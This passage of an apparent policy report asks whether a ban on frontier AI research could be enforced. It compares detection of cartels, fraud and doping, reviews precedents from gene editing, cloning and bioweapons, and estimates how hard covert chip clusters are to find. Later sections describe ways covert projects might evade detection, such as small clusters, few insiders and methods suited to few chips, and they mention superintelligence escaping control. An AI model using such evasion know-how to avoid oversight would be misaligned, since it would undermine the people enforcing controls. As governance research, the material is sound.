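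These are large effects, but the evidence for them is indirect. Economists have since challenged the common assumption that leniency leaves the rest of enforcement unchanged. Prosecutors who are busy with confessions may start fewer investigations of their own, so discoveries could fall even if cartels were as common as before. Cartels whose members trusted one another would then be safer than without leniency. In Europe, Steffen Brenner (2009) found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 programme made collusion harder, though his data end soon after the Commission strengthened the programme in 2002. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, but in some experiments the cartels that still form charge higher prices.

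Nobody has a reliable figure for how many cartels exist. Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard (1991) studied cartels that American prosecutors caught between 1961 and 1988, and estimated that a cartel's chance of being caught in any year was at most 13–17%. Their data leave out cartels that were never caught, so the true rate was probably lower. At 15% a year, a cartel would have a 44% chance of going undetected for five years. Peter Ormosi (2014) applied a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, and concluded that the European Commission discovered fewer than a fifth of the companies in cartels.

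### How much corporate fraud stays hidden?

The sudden collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large American listed companies, including Enron, an energy company whose false accounts came to light in late 2001. Andersen's other clients then had to find new auditors, who had good reason to look for problems. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for the next scandal.

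In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the extra scrutiny after Andersen's collapse could not have deterred it. They assumed that Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other companies, and that all of the clients' cheating came out after the collapse. If both assumptions are true, dividing the rate of discovered fraud at other companies by the rate at former Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that normally comes to light.

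The paper's figures imply that 51 of the 353 Andersen clients (14.4%) and 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9%) had serious accounting corrections. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a ratio of 0.34. For frauds that auditors detected, the ratio is 0.29, based on only 21 cases. Pooling the two measures gives a best estimate that one-third of fraud is detected, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. Broader measures of securities fraud gave ratios of about one-half.

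Dyck and colleagues found no sign that Andersen's clients cheated more than other companies before the collapse, which weakens the most obvious objection, that Andersen attracted dishonest clients. The difference between the two groups also largely disappeared in 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. The other assumption, that all fraud at Andersen's clients was exposed, is less plausible. Some must have stayed hidden, which would make the true share detected even lower than one-third.

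In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later discovered. Dividing that figure by the share of frauds that are detected gives a total of about 10%, including undiscovered frauds, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. These are alleged frauds, because the companies settled the cases before a court could rule on their intent. The data cover 1998 to 2005, before the United States began its main programme of rewards for whistleblowers.

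### Paying people to report fraud

Employees often know about a fraud long before any regulator does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined all reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger role in detection than investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Access to information and financial rewards both made people more likely to report fraud. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where a federal law gives whistleblowers a share of money recovered for the government, but only 14% elsewhere. Whistleblowers had good reason to want compensation, because most employees who were publicly named lost their jobs or had their duties changed.

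Congress extended rewards to securities fraud in 2010. To qualify, a whistleblower must volunteer original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and the reward is 10–30% of the money the government collects (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). By September 2024 the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. Awards in the next two financial years, including $158 million reported in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), bring the total to more than $2.4 billion.

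Annual payments fell from $600 million in the 2023 financial year to $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*, before partly recovering in 2026. Future awards may fall because they depend on successful cases and the SEC is bringing fewer cases. Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) counts 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 financial year, down from 784 three years earlier.

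Rewards also attract poor information. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 financial year, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. Even without those 12,000, the SEC received more than 300 tips for every person it gave an award that year, though the comparison is rough because cases take years. An agency needs a large staff to find the few tips that matter.

The programme may deter fraud as well as expose it. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) compared companies that the 2010 law newly exposed to paid whistleblowers with companies that already faced similar state laws. They estimated that accounting fraud became 12–22% less likely at the newly exposed companies. That reduction is useful but would leave most of the fraud in place.

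### Why drug tests miss most doping

Sports authorities can test athletes' bodies, which seems a great advantage over searching company files. Tests can still miss doping because many drugs leave the body within days and athletes can take small doses when they do not expect a test. Only 1–2% of the samples that the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) oversees each year test positive.

In *Doping in two elite athletics competitions assessed by randomized-response surveys*, Ulrich, Pope and colleagues (2018) tried to measure doping by surveying 2,167 athletes at the 2011 World Championships in Athletics and the 2011 Pan-Arab Games in a way that protected them. Each athlete thought of a date unknown to the researchers, such as a relative's birthday, and used it to decide which of two questions to answer. One was about doping in the past year and the other was harmless. Nobody who saw a "yes" could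 tell which question the athlete had answered.

The researchers could still work out the overall rate of doping. Suppose the date sends two-thirds of athletes to the doping question and one-third to a harmless question that half of them will answer "yes". About 17% of all athletes will therefore say "yes" to the harmless question. If 46% say "yes" in total, the other 29% must come from the doping question. Two-thirds of athletes answered that question, so the doping rate is 29% divided by two-thirds, or about 44%.

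From a survey, Ulrich and colleagues estimated that 43.6% of athletes at the World Championships and 57.1% at the Pan-Arab Games had doped in the past year. Only 0.5% of drug tests at the World Championships and 3.6% at the Pan-Arab Games were positive, according to the University of Tübingen, where Ulrich works. The gap somewhat overstates the failure of testing, because the survey covered a year and a urine test may cover only a few days.

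The survey may also overstate doping, because athletes who rushed through the form and answered at random would push the estimate towards 50%. Andrea Petróczi, one of the original researchers, and colleagues used a different survey method and published considerably lower estimates for the same two events in *Hidden figures* (2022). Blood records suggest a rate of about 14%, which is still several times the rate of positive tests.

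Whistleblowers exposed doping in Russia that testing had missed. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for the country's anti-doping agency, began writing to WADA in 2010. In 2014 he and his wife, the runner Yuliya Stepanova, went to a German broadcaster with secret recordings of athletes and coaches discussing drugs. In 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former head of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, revealed that his staff had passed urine samples through a hole in the laboratory wall at night during the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. Security officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof bottles, and the staff replaced the contents with clean urine. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for WADA, concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had taken part in or benefited from the cover-up of positive tests.

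A first intentional doping offence usually brings a four-year ban, and an athlete who helps to expose others can have up to three-quarters of it suspended. It is unclear how much any of these rules has reduced doping. Extreme blood values became rarer in professional cycling after 2008, when the sport began keeping a long-term blood record, called a biological passport, for each rider. Riders may have stopped doping or switched to smaller doses.

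| | Cartels | Corporate fraud | Doping |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common | Unknown | About 10% of large US listed companies in a year | 44% and 57% of athletes at two events; other estimates are much lower |
| Share detected | At most 13–17% a year in the US; under a fifth of companies involved in the EU | About one-third | Unknown; 0.5% and 3.6% of tests at the two events were positive |
| Main means of detection | Confessions in return for leniency | Employees, journalists and industry regulators | Drug tests, blood records and whistleblowers |
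| Maximum or usual penalty | In the US, 10 years in prison; company fines of $100 million or more | In the US, 20 years in prison for criminal securities fraud | Four-year ban for a first intentional offence |
| Effect on compliance | About 59% fewer new cartels after the 1993 reform, by an indirect estimate | Accounting fraud 12–22% less likely at companies newly exposed to paid whistleblowers | Little firm evidence |

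### Which methods would work against covert AI research?

A large covert AI project would have much in common with a corporate fraud. It would need engineers, suppliers and a payroll, and it would leave invoices and training logs that could support a witness's story. If each person who understood the project had a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, a group of 50 would have a 64% chance of exposure each year, and a group of five less than 10%. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues who all believed in the project might stay silent together. Managers could also lower the risk by telling fewer people what the work was for.

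Leniency would need some changes to work on covert AI projects. It works on cartels partly because the members are rivals, and each would profit if the others paid heavy fines. A covert project would usually be a single organisation whose members shared the gains and could pay one another to stay loyal. Leniency for the organisation would achieve little, so the 1994 American policy of leniency for individuals is the better model. Even the lowest-paid engineer with access to the logs could then report the project in return for leniency.

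Rewards based on a percentage of sanctions would also suit a ban on AI research badly, because an offender who goes to prison, or a start-up that has spent its money on chips, may have nothing left to collect. In 2025, the SEC granted a whistleblower an award but paid nothing because it had collected no money. A government would do better to promise a fixed sum. It would also have to offer protection from prosecution, because the best-informed witnesses would probably have committed the crime themselves. The SEC reduces awards to people who took part in the misconduct, as it did four times in the 2025 financial year.

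None of this would catch a researcher who worked alone. She would have no accomplice who might confess and no employees who might report her for a reward. Doping is the closest comparison, because an athlete can do it with little help, but investigators have no equivalent of a blood test for banned research. They would have to notice her chips or wait for her to publish. For now, she is a minor threat because frontier research needs so much computing power.

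Hidden violations are more dangerous when a state protects the violators. Russia could defeat doping tests because its officials controlled the laboratory, much as the Soviet Union had earlier hidden a biological weapons programme from the other parties to the treaty banning it. The whistleblowers in the Russian case, the Stepanovs and Rodchenkov, all left the country before they went public. A foreign government's promise of immunity does little to protect a scientist who cannot leave his country, and his own government may treat a report as treason.

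Late discovery is also much more useful in sport and business than it would be after a superintelligence had escaped control. Sports authorities can keep samples for ten years and retest them with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes. Officials can then take back medals, and courts can make a dishonest company compensate its investors.

Detecting violations at the rates seen in these areas would not be enough on its own to enforce an AI ban. If seven of the 20 covert projects in the earlier example were closed at the start, about the share of corporate frauds that come to light, the ten-year risk would fall only from 63% to 48%. For the ban to work, fear of informers would also have to keep most projects from starting.

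## Have criminal bans on scientific research worked before?

Governments already threaten scientists with prison for some kinds of work. In many countries it is a crime to start a pregnancy with a genetically edited or cloned embryo, or to make a biological weapon. Only three gene-edited children and no cloned ones are known to have been born, but the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on biological weapons for more than fifteen years.

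A forbidden activity may be rare because people fear the law, because it is too difficult, or because hardly anybody wants to do it. If few people wanted to do the research a ban covered, its rarity is little evidence that a ban would work on AI, which many companies want to build.

### The first gene-edited babies

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo that becomes a child, who can pass the change on to later generations. China had already banned it when He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, began his experiment. Standards under a 2001 health ministry rule prohibited genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction, and ethics guidelines from 2003 prohibited implanting edited research embryos. But the guidelines set no penalties, according to the Library of Congress's *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018), and the 2001 rule capped a clinic's fine at 30,000 yuan, about $4,300. No offence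 in the criminal code mentioned gene editing.

Dr He wanted to make children resistant to HIV by disabling the CCR5 gene. His team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019). Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had healthy people take the men's blood tests, according to a statement by official investigators quoted in *Making sense of it all*. Two of the women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies.

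*The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that about 60 people outside the study knew or suspected what Dr He was doing before it became public. The count comes from his publicist, Ryan Ferrell. Any of them could have raised the alarm. Some told Dr He that he was making a mistake, and one, the Nobel laureate Craig Mello, asked not to be kept informed, but the experiment went ahead.

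If all 60 had known for a year, and each had a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure would have been 70%. One case is not enough to show that 2% is too high, and many of the 60 learned of the work late. Still, they had little reason to go to the authorities, since they faced no penalty for silence and could expect no reward for reporting. It was also unclear whom a scientist in California should tell about a clinic in Shenzhen. *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposes a channel for such reports.

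Dr He accidentally exposed the work himself. He wanted to publish in *Nature*, which requires researchers to register human trials before they submit a paper, so on 8 November 2018 he belatedly added his trial to a public Chinese registry. A reporter found the entry, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019), and broke the story on 25 November, when the twins were a month old.

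In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted Dr He and two colleagues of practising medicine illegally. He received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, a hundred times the maximum for a clinic under the 2001 rule. One colleague received two years and the other a suspended sentence of 18 months (Liu 2020, *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*). According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?*, many lawyers thought the court had stretched the law, because prosecutors had mostly used it against people who carried out dangerous medical procedures rather than researchers.

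China then created a specific offence, which took effect on 1 March 2021. Anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo faces up to three years in prison in a serious case, and three to seven in a particularly serious one. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* notes that the law does not define "serious". The maximum in Britain for similar conduct is ten years, according to Liu.

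### Has the law prevented more gene-edited babies?

No further births have come to light, but that is weak evidence that the new Chinese law works. The authorities missed the first case until a journalist found it, and they could have missed another. Scientists also saw Dr He lose his job, his company and his reputation before any court sentenced him, which may have deterred them even without the law.

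Within months of the scandal, the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced that he would implant edited embryos, at first to protect the children of women whose HIV did not respond to drugs. He then turned to inherited deafness and was in contact with at least one couple, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, say that he has not carried out the plan because the Russian authorities have not approved it. Withholding approval was enough to stop Rebrikov, who asked for permission, but it would not have stopped Dr He, who forged his approval.

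Technical danger is another explanation. The editing tool that Dr He used cuts both strands of the DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or the loss of a whole chromosome. Newer methods change a single DNA letter. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026) describes two studies that used one of these methods to edit human embryos with unprecedented precision, though scientists warned that major obstacles remain. Demand is also limited, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and implant a healthy one.

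As editing becomes safer, it should become easier to see how much the law matters. If danger was the main restraint, attempts should become more common everywhere. If the law was the main restraint, attempts should move to countries with weaker rules, or happen only after legislators change them.

Several American startups are now an early test of whether such bans work. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised $30 million, according to Fortune (2025). Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and that one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. Neither Preventive nor Origin is known to have started a pregnancy.

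American law allows them to prepare. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford, told KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* that no federal statute makes it illegal to edit a human embryo. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authority once somebody transfers the embryo into a woman, but Congress forbids the agency to consider applications to do that. Tie told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she hopes to collect enough safety data to persuade Congress to lift this ban. Preventive has considered testing in the United Arab Emirates, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation cited by The Independent.

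Lobbying for a new law and looking for a friendlier country both suggest that the legal barrier is real but may only delay or relocate the work. Dr He had the idea of using a friendlier country as early as 2017, when he asked a consultant to find investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company in China or Thailand, Cohen reports.

Dr He cannot easily go abroad, because the Chinese government has taken his passport. He told the New York Times in January 2026 that he was editing genes again in Beijing, but only in mice, and that a government-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had recently offered him a job, according to a summary in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, *滿血復活？首創「基改嬰兒」賀建奎：中國基因編輯技術將席捲全球* (2026). His sentence ended years ago, so the travel ban probably does more than the conviction to keep him from repeating the experiment in a country with looser rules. A government that values his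 skills may also enforce the law less reliably than it did in 2019.

### Why has nobody cloned a person?

A reproductive clone is a child with the same genes as somebody who already exists. To make one, a scientist would put the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, then implant the embryo in a woman. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep this way in 1996. The announcement of her birth the following year led many governments to ban using the method on people.

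Human reproductive cloning carries a prison sentence of up to 30 years in France, 15 in Australia, and ten in Britain and Japan. Britain passed its first specific ban in under three weeks in 2001, after a judge ruled that an older embryo law did not cover cloned embryos because it defined an embryo by fertilisation. Higher courts later disagreed with him. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted in 2001 and again in 2003 for a ban with up to ten years in prison, but the Senate never passed it. Some states have their own bans, and the FDA claims the power to stop any attempt at human cloning.

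Governments failed to agree on a worldwide treaty against human cloning, although almost all of them opposed cloning babies. France and Germany proposed a treaty at the United Nations in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted it to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, which countries such as Britain wanted to keep legal. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

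The treaty's failure seems to have made no difference, since no credible case of a cloned baby has emerged anywhere, including in places with no criminal ban. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, announced the birth of a cloned baby in December 2002 but never offered proof.

The method's poor success rate is probably a large part of the reason. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Primates took two more decades. In 2018, Zhen Liu and colleagues in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by this method. They had implanted 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogates to get two healthy infants. With cells from an adult, which most people who wanted a clone would need, they implanted 181 embryos in 42 surrogates. Two infants were born alive, and both soon died. A doctor who tried this on people would need dozens of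 women willing to risk miscarriage, and it would be hard to keep all of them quiet.

There is also little sign of demand for human cloning. Some people pay an American company around $50,000 for a cloned dog, but infertile people can usually have a child through ordinary fertility treatment or with donated eggs or sperm. If surveys of fertility clinics found that they refuse many requests for cloning, the law would look more important. The evidence that bans work would be much stronger if cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment and clones still appeared only where no law forbade them. At present the bans may deter a few reckless doctors, but the difficulty of cloning and the low demand for it would explain the record almost as well without them.

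### The Soviet programme behind the treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Members may not develop, produce or keep biological weapons, and must prohibit them on their own territory. Britain made these acts punishable by life imprisonment in 1974, and the United States did the same in 1990. But the treaty provides no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union was a permanent member and could veto any action against itself.

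The Soviet government helped to write the treaty and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made drugs and vaccines. Its institutes worked on weapons using anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it had about 30,000 employees at its height, and that the whole programme, including the army's laboratories, had about twice as many.

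Foreign governments had clues. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues were able to visit the city after the Soviet Union collapsed, and *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) traced the deaths to a plume of airborne spores.

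The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. In October 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force, he defected to Britain while visiting Paris and described the programme to British intelligence. Britain and the United States pressed the Soviet leadership, and in January 1991 their experts visited several sites, where their hosts obstructed them. In 1992 Alibek left for the United States, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it.

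Tens of thousands of people kept the secret, or at least kept it from leaking in usable form. They worked for the state, in institutes that told most of them little, and the secret police watched them. They had no reason to fear prosecution at home, and neither would the scientists on any secret state AI project.

Other countries' restraint is also weak evidence that the treaty worked. President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because the country had nuclear weapons and little military use for germs. South Africa joined the treaty in 1975 but began a secret chemical and biological programme in the early 1980s. Government archives would help to show why countries held back. If defence ministry records showed that ministers cancelled a planned programme because of the treaty, that would be strong evidence that it worked, whereas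 plans dropped because the weapons seemed useless would be evidence against it.

Private groups face domestic criminal law more directly, but technical difficulty has stopped them as well. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, sprayed anthrax in Tokyo in 1993, but it used a harmless vaccine strain and nobody is known to have fallen ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government scientist with legal access to a dangerous strain, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. He died before he could stand trial.

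Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2014), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the Soviet and other bioweapons programmes achieved less than their budgets suggest, because making weapons depends on practical skill that spreads through teamwork. Secrecy limits that spread by preventing people in separate groups from learning from one another's mistakes. If she is right, a ban can slow a covert project by forcing it into secrecy, even when it fails to stop it. A ban could slow a hidden AI laboratory in the same way, to the extent that its researchers depended on unwritten know-how.

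### A pause without police

Scientists have also restrained themselves without the threat of prison. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Berg's group feared that a bacterium with new genes might spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions matched to the risk, and to defer the most dangerous experiments.

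Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere observed the pause. But it was easy to observe, because it lasted about seven months, covered a few kinds of experiment, and affected a small field in which most people knew one another and depended on public grants. From 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made the precautions a condition of its funding. It relaxed them as experiments failed to produce the feared dangers.

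Some researchers broke the later rules. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA to treat two patients in Italy and Israel while his own university was still considering his request. He resigned as head of his department's blood and cancer division and lost federal grants, but no court tried him. Like the embryo startups now, he got around a rule by working in another country.

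Asilomar suggests that criminal law is unnecessary when researchers share a fear, the pause is short and funders agree. It is much less clear what would have happened if the pause had lasted for decades, or if companies had already been earning money from the experiments. Private companies already dominate AI research, and Berg warned in a 2008 essay for *Nature* that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it is too late to repeat what his colleagues did.

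Others doubt that the Asilomar conference is a good model. Senator Ted Kennedy complained in 1975 that the scientists were making public policy in private, according to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*. AI researchers would face the same complaint if they held a conference to decide which experiments were too dangerous, which is one argument for letting a legislature decide.

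### How similar is AI?

| | Edited or cloned babies | Biological weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Small so far | Almost none; the customers are armies | Large, with products already on sale |
| Capable people | Staff of fertility and genetics laboratories in many countries | Thousands in state programmes, few elsewhere | Perhaps tens of thousands |
| Equipment | An ordinary fertility laboratory | Much the same as for vaccines and drugs | Thousands of specialised chips |
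| Speed of progress | About two decades from cloned sheep to cloned monkeys | Slow, even with state money | Compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year |
| Can others copy the result? | No; each child needs a new pregnancy | Partly; microbes multiply, but weapons need skilled makers | Yes, exactly and almost for free |

AI research looks easier to police than embryo editing or biological weapons research because of the equipment it needs. A fertility clinic that edits embryos looks like any other clinic, and Biopreparat could pass for a drug company because it used similar machines. Frontier AI needs thousands of chips, which are expensive, come from few suppliers and use a great deal of electricity. Proposals for inspecting these chips therefore have more physical evidence to rely on than the biological weapons treaty did, provided that frontier AI continues to need so many.

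That condition may not last, because AI progresses so quickly. At the current rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. If a ban made research on algorithms 4.5 times slower, as in the earlier example, the factor would be about 11. Legislators who banned cloning did not face such rapid progress, and more than two decades later the method still barely works in primates.

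Commercial value probably matters more than any other difference. Governments give up little by banning a product few people want, and few companies will pay lawyers to overturn the ban. With AI, governments would also fear losing to their rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might have only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Offenders who seek profit may also be harder to catch. Dr He had to publish because he wanted fame, but a company could profit from a forbidden AI system secretly, by using it to trade shares or write software.

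The Shenzhen court convicted Dr He after the babies were born, but it could still prevent him from treating other couples, and nobody could copy the children. A conviction would achieve much less against someone who had already published a model's weights, because other people could keep copying them.

The embryo laws mostly forbid one physical act, implanting the embryo, and leave much of the preceding research legal. In a survey of 96 countries described by Zou and colleagues, 11 allowed laboratory editing of embryos, and none allowed anyone to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Unlike American nuclear secrecy law, these laws also leave scientists free to publish. This limit is clear to judges and acceptable to most researchers, but it lets the method improve until the forbidden step becomes easy. The AI proposals also cover earlier research, so they would have to restrain many more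 people.

Researchers disagree about how much these precedents show. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas argues that technological restraint has been more common than people assume, and that people who believe technology is unstoppable are reading history selectively. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, doubts that a global ban on powerful AI could work. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), he points to how poorly governments have kept earlier arms control agreements. Scher and colleagues, who want a ban, accept that bans "are not usually the best way to address dangerous technologies" but make an exception for superintelligence because of the danger.

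Maas is right that restraint happens, but cloning shows how hard it is to tell whether the law caused it. Thierer's examples mainly concern governments, and the Soviet case is weak evidence of whether a private company would risk losing its charter and having its executives imprisoned. The embryo cases are more relevant to companies, and they suggest that most scientists obey even a weak rule as long as the forbidden work is dangerous and unprofitable.

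Researchers may not obey a ban on heritable genome editing for long once it is shown to work as a treatment. Howard Bauchner, then editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, told MIT Technology Review that organ transplants and in vitro fertilisation also provoked profound ethical debates, which faded as the treatments proved successful. Opinion on heritable editing may already be moving the same way. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research reclassified it from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted", according to Zou and colleagues. Heritable editing has not yet been shown to work as a treatment, whereas millions of people already use AI, so a ban on developing AI further would meet strong resistance from the start.

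## How would the authorities find banned AI research?

Investigators looking for a covert AI project can search for its chips, its people or its records. A project with many chips is hard to hide, because chips use a lot of electricity and turn it into heat. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. Some useful AI research needs only a few chips and a few researchers, which leaves investigators much less to look for.

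### Large sites and small ones

Scher and colleagues judge that a site with 100,000 H100s, or other chips of the same combined capacity, is easy to find, and that one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy to find. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Investigators might miss a site with 1,000 H100s, where a training run could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days.

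| H100s at the site | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | About a day | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | Becoming difficult | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | Challenging | 2 years | Year 2 |

Under the assumptions Scher and colleagues make, the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, the level at which the treaty requires approval. It would take two years to reach the prohibited level, which is a hundred times higher. They assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which gives an H100 a speed of about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and that half of this capacity does useful work. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second. With 16-bit numbers,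 which are slower to process, both times double.

Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 partly because few individuals own that many and partly because a lower limit would be even harder to enforce. The text of their draft treaty gives members 120 days to locate and register every cluster above the limit, but the accompanying schedule contradicts this by allowing two years for the smallest clusters.

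In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) similarly think that investigators could find most sites with at least about 10,000 H100s if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to find. The figure is based on a single test, in which a program by Joshua Clymer searched satellite images for data centres. The program recognised every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may have better methods, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner could keep even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips hidden.

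Investigators could also use ownership records to find chips. Of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, which would still leave around a million unaccounted for. Most of those presumably have lawful owners, but a million chips would be enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

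Better algorithms would make the search harder. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today will take 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four. If a ban made research on algorithms 4.5 times slower, each tenfold drop would take more than nine years. A research ban would give investigators more time, but only if they could enforce it against researchers, who often need far fewer chips than the companies that train the largest models.

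### How many chips does a new idea need?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much hardware past discoveries took. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he added up the operations in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it and estimated the speed of the hardware. He then calculated how many of the innovations would have been possible under various hardware limits. By his estimates, a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half.

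The transformer is the most striking example, because its inventors ran their experiments on eight older Nvidia chips whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. A quarter of the innovations needed hardly any computing in total, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips for a short test. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across a large cluster, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

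So the draft treaty would let someone own, without monitoring, twice the hardware that about half of these innovations needed. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world.

Barnett's figures probably understate how much computing power the research took. He could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work to check that an idea still helps in larger models. He also left out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and all work on post-training, when developers refine a model after its main training. On the other hand, researchers with few chips would use them more carefully than these researchers had to. Barnett co-wrote the draft treaty, and his result supports its case for restricting research as well as chips.

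The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation is also growing, and it roughly doubled each year in Barnett's data. If that continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s, and investigators would have some chance of finding a cluster of that size.

### Why small experiments are often not enough

A covert group would eventually need more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. The benefit of both depends on how much compute a developer has. This estimate relies on extrapolation, but if roughly right, it means a group with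 eight chips could invent an important method, see little improvement and abandon it.

Even a group that recognised its discovery might be unable to use it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that better algorithms may help little until developers have enough compute to use them. A covert group would then need its own large cluster, which investigators might find, or time on someone else's, which inspectors might be monitoring.

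A less reassuring explanation in the same paper is that developers may have found methods that suit large clusters because they were working with large clusters. Barnett considers it plausible that strict limits on hardware would push researchers to look for methods that suit a few chips. Covert research could then shift towards the kind of AI that is hardest for the authorities to find. Nobody knows how much progress researchers would make this way, because the leading companies have had little reason to try it.

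### Finding projects that nobody has declared

Scher's 2026 catalogue lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether people are obeying a research ban. Eight are for covert projects, twelve for organisations the authorities already know about, and five for chips that their owners have declared. The other three would stop dangerous AI systems, methods and data from being developed or spreading. He does not claim that all of them are ready, or even desirable.

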